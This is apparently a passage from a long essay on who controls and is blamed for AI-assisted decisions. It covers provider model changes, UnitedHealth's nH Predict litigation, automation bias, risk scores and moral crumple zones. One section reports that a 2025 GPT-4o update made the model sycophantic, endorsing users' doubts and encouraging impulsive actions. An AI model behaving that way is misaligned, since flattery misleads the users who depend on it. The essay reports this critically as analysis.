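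Pinning a model version gives the deployer some control, but only until the provider retires that version, and the date can depend on the host. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until 10 September. Pinning also may not keep everything around the model constant, such as safety filters or the provider's standing instructions. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model described in the provider's published safety tests. They scored what companies disclose, so their results do not show how often models change unannounced.

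Organisations normally review changes they make to their own systems. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that this review misses a provider's new release, because the deployer did not make the change. The deployer can test a new version before adopting it only if the provider lets it stay on the old one.

Even a deployer that notices a difference may not find the cause. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming tasks to several Claude models. One model wrote code for a database task that passed every test one day, but the code it wrote for the same task the next day failed a test. They took this as a sign of an unannounced change. But they ran each task only three to five times, and the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the difference may have been due to chance. They argue more generally that a deployer cannot easily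 tell chance from a new model, a new safety policy or a change in the provider's computers.

Providers can have the same difficulty with their own systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One fault sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but after engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Another fault came from a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a chip) that another team had developed. Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting. The share of misdirected requests also varied by host. It peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent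 on Google's, so two banks using the same model through different hosts could have faced very different risks.

A product can also change while the model stays the same. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, because long waits sometimes made the program seem frozen. It told users about the new default, and most kept it, but Anthropic reversed the change a month later after complaints. A separate bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning during some sessions. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, that bug had passed several code reviews and automated tests, and engineers took more than a week to find its cause. Anthropic had full control over the default but, for a time, very little over the bug, although users experienced both as the tool getting worse.

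### Records that leave out the cause

Suppose the electrician complains in January about the October refusal. The bank finds a log with his statements, an income estimate of €2,300 a month and the rating of 57. The bank cannot tell from the log whether the provider had changed the model, the integrator had edited the prompt or somebody at the bank had moved the threshold. Rerunning the application would show what the system does in January, which may differ from what it did in October.

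*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026), an article for privacy professionals, reports that such gaps are common, but gives no figures. Companies often log the inputs and outputs of an AI service, but not the model version, prompt, configuration or thresholds. They may also leave out the documents the system looked up and any processing of the model's answer. Without these records, the organisation that has to explain a decision may be unable to reconstruct it, even if everyone involved is willing to help.

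Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. The bank sets its own threshold and could record it with every decision, and the integrator writes the prompt and could keep each version. The model version is harder to record reliably, because the bank has to rely on the name the provider reports, which nobody outside can check. Yet Abraham and Bucknall found that one hosting service, Replicate, identifies each model by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer who records the code can later confirm that the model is identical. This suggests that the model version is often missing because of what companies choose to offer, not because of a technical limit.

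A missing record also affects who gets the blame. The file will still contain the loan officer's name and the time she approved the refusal. If nobody can reconstruct the model's part in that decision, hers is the only contribution anyone can identify.

### Engineers, companies and managers

"The developer" can mean a programmer, a team or a company with thousands of employees, and they do not have the same control. In Poland the ministry's leadership, not the people who calculated the weights, made the most important choices. At the Danish Business Authority, data scientists built a trial version of each model, but a steering committee decided whether to put it to use, and outside consultants then installed and maintained it.

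An April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows that a developer's staff can notice a problem without having the final say over a release. The update made GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It endorsed users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. Automated tests gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their impressions against the other results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

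Individual developers also have some control. Grote and colleagues cite a study in which developers built a system for workers to report operational problems and designed it so that workers could also raise issues of their own, even against their managers' interests. Engineers have the most influence of this kind over details that nobody above them examines. Companies sometimes limit their engineers' control for good reasons. Anthropic found its 2025 faults harder to investigate because its privacy rules restrict when engineers may read customers' conversations.

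Grote and colleagues warn against simply moving the blame from users to developers. An engineer might then have to answer for a system that her managers released over her objections. Holding the company accountable avoids this only if the company does not pass the blame down to her.

### The decision to release

Developers can choose whether to release a system even when they cannot predict its behaviour. This is a strong reply to those who say that their systems are beyond anyone's control, and the ChatGPT update supports it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning that the company had deployed a model with such different goals from those it wanted. OpenAI failed to control the model's behaviour, but it did control the release. It could have waited and tested for sycophancy, a risk that its staff had already discussed, and it began to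 withdraw the update three days after completing the release. Of the three elements of control, OpenAI was short of predictability and, to some extent, transparency, but it had plenty of influence, whereas the loan officer has influence over only one refusal at a time.

Hindsight makes the reply look stronger than it is. Testers may often feel that a new model is slightly off, and OpenAI gave no figures on how often such impressions prove unfounded. A company that stopped every release over a vague doubt might never release anything. Anthropic describes no comparable warning of its compiler fault before the change went live. In choosing to release, it accepted only that something would eventually go wrong, as anyone who sells a complicated product does. This justifies holding a company to account for how well it tests, monitors and withdraws its systems, but it is a weaker reason to say that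 the company should have foreseen a particular error.

Companies also choose how predictable to make a system. Grote and colleagues describe teams competing to make Amazon's assistant Alexa more conversational. Most teams relied on scripted rules instead of large language models, which made it easier to keep conversations within acceptable limits. In another of their examples, researchers and a public health agency building a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool chose a model that everyone involved could understand over a slightly more accurate one. A developer who rejected a more predictable or understandable option cannot easily claim that nobody could have controlled the result.

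It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer could not fix a problem or decided not to. After Google's image recognition software labelled Black people as gorillas, the company reportedly just blocked the category. Grote and colleagues note that it remained unclear whether its developers could not find a better solution or lacked the resources to look for one. The company's records might settle such a question, but customers and people harmed by the system seldom see them.

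The reply also applies further along the supply chain. The integrator chose to build an unpredictable model into lending software, and the bank chose to rely on that software when refusing loans. Neither could change the model, but each could have kept it out of lending decisions or tested it on the accounts of self-employed people. The loan officer made no such choice, because her employer had installed the software before the electrician applied.

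## Why do users seldom overrule the system, and do they overrule it well?

The loan officer who confirmed the refusal of the electrician's loan had the authority to approve it instead. Users with this authority seldom use it. Often they have no reason to, because the system is correct in most cases. But the way an organisation times, measures and supervises their work can also stop them from overruling an output they believe is wrong.

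### The pressures of work

Suppose a claims reviewer has eight hours to close 40 files. Confirming the system's recommendation takes her 10 minutes. Overruling it takes 30, because she has to gather evidence and write a justification. If she confirmed every recommendation, she would have 80 minutes to spare. Each override takes 20 minutes longer than a confirmation, so she has time for only four a day. She can therefore overrule at most 10 per cent of the recommendations, even if she thinks a quarter of them are wrong.

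Organisations often ask for reasons only when a user departs from the output, as Poland's employment offices did. This discourages arbitrary decisions of the kind that Dutch student-grant officials once made, but it also makes wrongly overruling the system riskier for the user than wrongly following it. A user who follows a wrong recommendation has done what most of her colleagues would have done, while one who overrules a correct recommendation has left her name and reasons on file for critics to use. If a wrong override would cause her three times as much trouble as a wrong acceptance, she protects herself best by overruling only when she is more than 75 per cent sure that the system is wrong.

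Targets can also discourage overrides without mentioning them. A manager may set targets for how long cases take, what they cost or how closely the results match the system's predictions. An American insurer reportedly set the last kind for staff who oversee nursing-home stays, and the dispute over it has reached a federal court.

### nH Predict

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. Many choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides the cover. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, sells such plans, and in 2020 it bought naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care after a hospital stay. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, estimates among other things how long a patient will stay in a nursing home. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the tool in 2023 for the health news outlet STAT, in articles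 reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

A naviHealth employee enters the patient's diagnosis and answers questions such as how much trouble he has eating with a spoon. The software compares him with similar people in a database of six million patients. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated a stay of 17 days. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who researches algorithmic bias, told STAT that length of stay is "not some biological variable". Some earlier patients went home because they could no longer pay, and others stayed because they had no family to look after them. The software's estimates therefore reflect how long people stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay.

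UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, sets out formal rules that give the prediction no authority. Care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, follow each patient's stay. They can approve further cover but cannot refuse it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether a patient still qualifies, she refers the case to a medical director, a physician who reviews it individually against Medicare's criteria. About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors. On paper this favours the patient, because a coordinator can extend a stay alone but ending it also requires a medical director.

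According to STAT, performance targets discouraged coordinators from departing from the algorithm's projections. Internal documents set a goal for 2022 of keeping stays within 3 per cent of the projected days, narrowed to less than 1 per cent for 2023. naviHealth calculated the figure across all of a coordinator's patients. If the algorithm projected 100 days in total for ten patients, meeting the 2023 goal meant keeping their combined stays under 101 days.

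One coordinator usually had 27 patients on her list, but had 40 in one recent week. If each of the 27 had an estimate of 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and the 1 per cent target would allow her about four and a half extra days across all of them. A single patient who needed an extra week would put her over the target unless others left early. Some would, since the 2023 figure included people who soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. The earlier 3 per cent target would have allowed her nearly two weeks.

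Three former employees told STAT that missing the target exposed them to discipline, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. They also said the company refused most of their requests to extend a stay. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, lost her job in 2023. She said this was because of her results, including length of stay, and late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. When one 78-year-old man could not yet climb the stairs to his home, a manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them on his bottom. But Lynch also said Medicare's rules did not seem to support extending his stay.

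UnitedHealth told STAT it was false that naviHealth used the tool to deny care or gave employees incentives to do so. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1 per cent target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and was not applied to individual patients. If a coordinator missed it, the spokesperson said, supervisors would look into the reasons. The company disputed the target's purpose but did not dispute that it existed. The evidence on how supervisors used it in practice comes from documents STAT obtained and from a few former staff, one of whom the company had dismissed.

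The company's description and the former employees' accounts could both be accurate. A physician may make every refusal on medical grounds while a target discourages coordinators from approving extensions themselves. The physician considers refusing only the cases that coordinators refer. UnitedHealth Group also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, although they remain responsible for the schedule. Coordinators may therefore review a patient with a short estimate sooner than one with a long estimate, even if nobody mentions the estimate when deciding whether the patient should leave.

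In 2019 naviHealth estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Records that STAT obtained show that at least one physician, a naviHealth medical director, cited this number when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not yet dress herself or push a walker without help. A judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. The case is weak evidence of how UnitedHealth's own medical directors work, because UnitedHealth was not her insurer and did not yet own naviHealth.

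### What the court has decided

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His estate and other patients or their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of physicians to deny coverage.

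In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's insurance documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court can examine whether the company kept that promise. The case therefore depends on the difference between nominal and actual control. If a physician signed each refusal, the court may have to decide how much of the decision the physician had to make personally.

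On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and the medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth had argued that much of what the plaintiffs wanted was irrelevant to a contract dispute. The plaintiffs were also entitled to documents on how the tool works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company had to identify the developers and the members of its internal AI Review Board, and to disclose any savings it had projected from buying naviHealth.

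She did not order UnitedHealth to produce the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines. This exclusion may matter less for the question of who decided. Source code could show how the software reached 17 days, but pay and discipline records are better evidence of whether an employee felt free to disregard the number. The exclusion matters more if the plaintiffs want to prove the estimates were inaccurate, because they will have to do so without seeing how the software calculated them.

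The order settled what each side may see but not whether nH Predict decided anyone's cover, which Elkins called a question for a later stage. She also cited a US Senate investigation that reported that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but the company introduced new staff and procedures along with the software, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the prediction.

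The deadline for handing over the documents later moved to 29 April, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. By the summer the parties were arguing about damages. One of the plaintiffs' theories, set out in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), was that members overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised human review. UnitedHealth wanted to reply with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. Elkins allowed the new defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). Three days later, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admitted that Lokken had a fractured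 leg and ankle and that it did not cover his care after the refusal, but it denied the core allegations. At that point the court had not certified the case as a class action.

The complaint about nH Predict alleges that about 90 per cent of refusals were reversed when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients did so. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, traces the "90% error rate" often quoted on social media to this allegation. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the reversal rate is weak evidence about the other 99,800 refusals. It also concerns decisions to stop paying, not the accuracy of a predicted length of stay. The low rate of appeals is worrying because it means that almost nobody outside the company checks whether its staff were right to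 go along with a prediction.

### Assistants, arbiters and managers

nH Predict would be one kind of tool if coordinators could take or leave its estimates, and quite another if their jobs depended on matching them. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, argue that this difference affects what workers need more than the software's technical autonomy does. They interviewed 16 American workers, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management or work that software schedules. Each had used a decision system for at least three months. The interviews took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace, and the workers demonstrated how they used the system.

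The systems had three roles. In healthcare, software acted as an assistant, suggesting diagnoses or marking suspicious areas on a scan, while doctors made the decision and were responsible for it. In finance, underwriting software acted as an arbiter, approving or refusing loans, and bank staff had to explain the result to customers. In the third group, software acted as a manager, allocating shifts or making recommendations that everyone expected staff to follow. Lee and colleagues use "manager" for any system whose output becomes the default that people organise their work around, even if nobody has formally given it authority.

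One term for accountability without control is "accountability-authority asymmetry". What helps a worker depends on the role. A radiologist wants information that lets her check a finding. A banker wants reasons and alternatives she can offer a disappointed customer, and a shop worker wants to be able to question a pattern in the schedule over several weeks. A better explanation would make the banker's conversations easier but would not give her any control over the loan.

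The roles also affect how to interpret a low override rate. A radiologist who never overrides the software may agree with it, whereas a banker who never does may have no means of overriding it. UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as an assistant, while the former employees say it had become a manager.

Lee and colleagues studied 16 people, too few to estimate how common any of these roles is. Each role also came almost entirely from one line of work, so some of the apparent differences between assistants and arbiters may be differences between doctors and bankers.

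### Why agreement rates mislead

A high rate of agreement between staff and a system is not enough, on its own, to show either that the system works well or that staff rubber-stamp its results. Officials sometimes use it as evidence of the former, as the designers of Poland's profiling tool did, while critics use it as evidence of the latter.

RisCanvi, a tool that the Catalan prison service introduced in 2009, estimates several risks, including that a prisoner will commit another violent offence or break the conditions of temporary leave. Prison professionals such as psychologists and social workers assess the prisoner on up to 43 items, and the software converts their answers into a rating of low, medium or high risk. The professionals may then change the result, but an official has said that they agree with it at least 95 per cent of the time.

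Part of this agreement may come from the professionals' own answers. A psychologist who thinks a prisoner is dangerous will probably rate several items accordingly, so the high risk the software reports will reflect her own opinion. She may also have no firm opinion until she sees the result, or she may disagree but decide that changing it is not worth the trouble. All three cases count as agreement in the statistics.

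It helps to separate the stages that an objection must pass through before it changes anything:

*share of outcomes changed = independent disagreement × overrides when disagreeing × overrides that stand*

Independent disagreement is the share of cases in which the user would have decided differently without seeing the system's output. The next term is the share of those cases in which the user overrules the system. The last term is the share of those overrides that survive review by a supervisor or anyone else who can reverse them. Two hypothetical offices with 1,000 cases each can have the same result for opposite reasons.

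| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| User would have decided differently | 200 (20%) | 40 (4%) |
| User overrules the system | 50 (25% of 200) | 40 (100% of 40) |
| Override stands | 40 (80% of 50) | 40 (100% of 40) |
| Outcomes changed | 4% | 4% |
| Recorded agreement | 95% | 96% |

In Office A, users keep quiet about 150 of their 200 disagreements, and supervisors reverse ten of the 50 overrides that remain. In Office B, users act on every disagreement, and their overrides always stand. Office B's users have far more actual control, although judging by the override log they would seem to have slightly less. The Catalan official's figure would fit either office.

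In Office A, management could help by giving users more time, removing a target or making it easier to record an override. These changes would make no difference in Office B, where users already act whenever they disagree with the system. They rarely disagree, perhaps because the system is excellent, or perhaps because they know too little about the cases to form a view of their own.

An organisation could estimate how often users independently disagree with the system by asking them to decide a random sample of cases before they see its output. It could then compare their decisions with the output and count how often users who disagreed kept to their own view. This takes extra time, and users who know they are being tested may think harder than usual, but it would reveal more than the override log. Surveys like the one of Polish counsellors are easier to run but less reliable.

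The formula leaves out control that users exercise before the output appears, such as the Polish counsellors' choice of answers. It also leaves out cases that never reach a user, and it counts a changed outcome the same way whether the user corrected an error or introduced one.

### Automation bias

Pressure at work affects whether users act on a disagreement with the system. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, can prevent the disagreement from arising. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which she misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

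The classic experiments used simulated cockpits. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor flight instruments, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it were much more likely to miss the event than students who had no aid, even though both groups could see accurate gauges.

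Experience makes users less likely to be misled by wrong suggestions, but it does not fully protect them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 82 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was right and about 45 per cent when it was wrong. The figures for inexperienced radiologists were about 80 and 20 per cent.

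Recent experiments have tested language models in the same way. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations, which they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those given sound advice. However, the trial used written cases and planted errors, whereas a doctor in ordinary practice can examine the patient again or ask a colleague.

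In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. People who had no recommendations, or unbiased ones, picked equally qualified candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Any of the qualified candidates was a reasonable choice, so no single recommendation need have looked wrong. A user who judges one case at a time is badly placed to notice a bias that appears only across many choices.

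Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found the opposite tendency, which they named algorithm aversion. People who saw an algorithm make mistakes often abandoned it, even when it had outperformed the human forecaster they chose instead. Users can therefore rely too much on a system whose errors they never see and too little on one they have seen fail, regardless of whether the system is right in the case at hand.

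In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed this research and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that such policies require. They often defer to bad advice, and when they overrule a system they often make the decision worse. In earlier experiments, Green and Yiling Chen found that lay people were poor at judging the accuracy of both an algorithm's predictions and their own, and did not rely on the algorithm more when it was more accurate. The main weakness of this evidence is that many participants were members of the public working from short case descriptions. Experienced caseworkers know things that such descriptions leave out, but they also have habits and targets that volunteers don't have.

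### When an override improves a decision

A competent user can make decisions less accurate by overruling the system whenever she disagrees with it. Suppose a system is right in 90 per cent of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a user working alone is right in 80 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 260 cases, and the system will be right in 180 of these and the user in 80. If she overruled it every time they disagreed, the number of correct decisions would fall from 900 to 800.

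She could do much better by choosing her cases. If she overruled the system only in the 60 cases where she had the strongest contrary evidence, and was right in 45, she would correct 45 errors and introduce 15. The number of correct decisions would rise to 930, more than she or the system could reach alone. Overruling 6 per cent of decisions would then be better than overruling 26 per cent. When both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides help only if more than half of them are right. A user who is less accurate than the system overall can achieve this only if she knows something about when the system fails.

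Experiments suggest that many people do not judge well when to overrule a system. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them where the AI was better. People who are good at a task may also be better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

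### Judges and risk scores

American courts provide some of the best evidence from real decisions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and on what conditions. Many courts give judges a score estimating the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again. The judge can depart from any recommendation that comes with the score.

In 2011, Kentucky made release without money bail the legal default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that among defendants with moderate scores, judges were more likely to override this default for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The judges' discretion thus added a racial disparity that the default alone would not have produced, although the scores themselves may also have been biased.

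It is hard to tell whether judges' overrides are correct because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) addressed this problem by studying a court that assigned cases to judges almost at random. The judges received similar defendants but released different shares of them, so the defendants released by lenient judges provide information about those detained by stricter ones. The researchers could then compare each judge's overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved.

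Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Some evidence suggests that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking but uninformative events. An average across all the judges would have hidden this minority, and a rule against overrides would have prevented their good overrides along with the bad ones.

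The algorithm did less well in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received a score and recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used points system, in about half of 1,891 cases and decided without them in the rest. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) reports that the recommendations did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate, and estimates that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse.

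The two results come from different courts, algorithms and measures of success, so they do not directly contradict each other. "Accurate" here means only that the decision matched what the defendant later did, and a judge may properly consider other things, such as whether a parent will lose a job while in jail. Together, the studies make it hard to defend any general claim that judges improve on risk scores, or the reverse.

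### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Since 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used an algorithm to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool searches county records and gives each report a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a greater risk that the child will later be removed from home. A call screener reads the score alongside what the caller has alleged. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to do otherwise.

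A technical fault provided a natural test of this. For a time the software miscalculated some of its inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been. They found that screeners had changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

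This is strong evidence against the view that frontline staff always defer to a machine. The screeners were doing their real jobs, did not know that some scores were faulty and had to overcome an obstacle to act on their doubts. They also had information that the tool lacked, because they knew the content of the call, and they could look at the family's records. A screener who saw a low score for a family with a long history of serious reports had a reason to distrust the score. The Swedish caseworker saw no score or threshold on her screen, so she had much less information to judge by.

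However, the fault showed only how screeners handled one kind of error. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong when it differed from the score the model would have produced with correct inputs. Screeners who notice such errors may still overlook errors in the model itself, such as a tendency to rate families as riskier because public agencies already hold more records on them.

Some later evidence suggests that screeners also compensated for the model. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of decisions and interviewed screeners for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. In Kentucky, by contrast,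 overrides widened the racial gap. The screeners said they considered the family's whole situation and adjusted for what the tool could not take into account. The smaller gap does not prove that each changed decision was right, and the findings on accuracy were more mixed.

The Allegheny screeners and the successful minority of judges had relevant information that the algorithm did not use. The doctors in Pakistan had their own medical knowledge, but they received the model's wrong answer together with the written case. This difference may explain some of the results, though no experiment has varied the user's information and the pressures of the job together in a real organisation.

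Users also need to keep their ability to judge cases unaided. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may account for part of the fall. If the doctors lost some skill by relying on the system, they will also have become worse at noticing what it misses.

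## Who is blamed for a harmful decision, and is the blame deserved?

After a harmful decision, the frontline user is usually the easiest person to identify, because her name is on the record and she acted last. Experiments and surveys can test whether people blame her more than the developer or the deployer. Whether she deserves the blame is a moral question that depends largely on how much control she had.

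### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, its human operator can absorb the blame despite having had only limited control. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a collision to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and its reputation at the expense of the nearest human. Elish says that this can happen by accident or by intention. She writes about how the press and the public see fault, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside.

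One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The control room also had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

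Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to what most of the coverage left out or put last. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. Yet the plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble, and workers had instructions to test valves in a way that saved time and money. The presidential commission that investigated found problems throughout the organisation, but stated in its report that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

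Her other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. The two in the cockpit were fairly junior and had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. By then the plane was at such a steep angle that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which is the correct response to a stall, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones.

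Elish argues that pilots are blamed partly because of how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that definition the one on Flight 447 worked, which left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed. Similarly, the Polish government's official position was that the counsellor made the final decision on each profile, so a wrong profile was her mistake by definition.

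People sometimes blame the machine instead of its operator. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish offers several reasons. The technicians could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only when patients said they felt pain. The software had clearly not worked as designed. The accidents also became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely reported accidents in which the operator visibly did something wrong and the system worked as designed. A wrongly refused loan rarely makes the news, so her theory predicts blame better for plane crashes than for most decisions by loan officers and caseworkers.

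### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the federal National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 45 miles an hour and was more than 100 metres away. But it never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it calculated that a collision was imminent, ordinary braking could no longer prevent it, and Uber had designed the system to leave emergencies to the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. She was looking down towards her phone, and she looked up about a second before impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

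The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react, as Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reports. Yet its chair, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link in a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first. One of those decisions was to switch off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo simulated the crash 20 times, and the car avoided the collision in 17 of them, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal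 self-driving crash*.

Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports that they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) gives both sides' arguments. The authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program Uber staff used, on a work phone. They also argued that Uber should have put a second employee in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez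 had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

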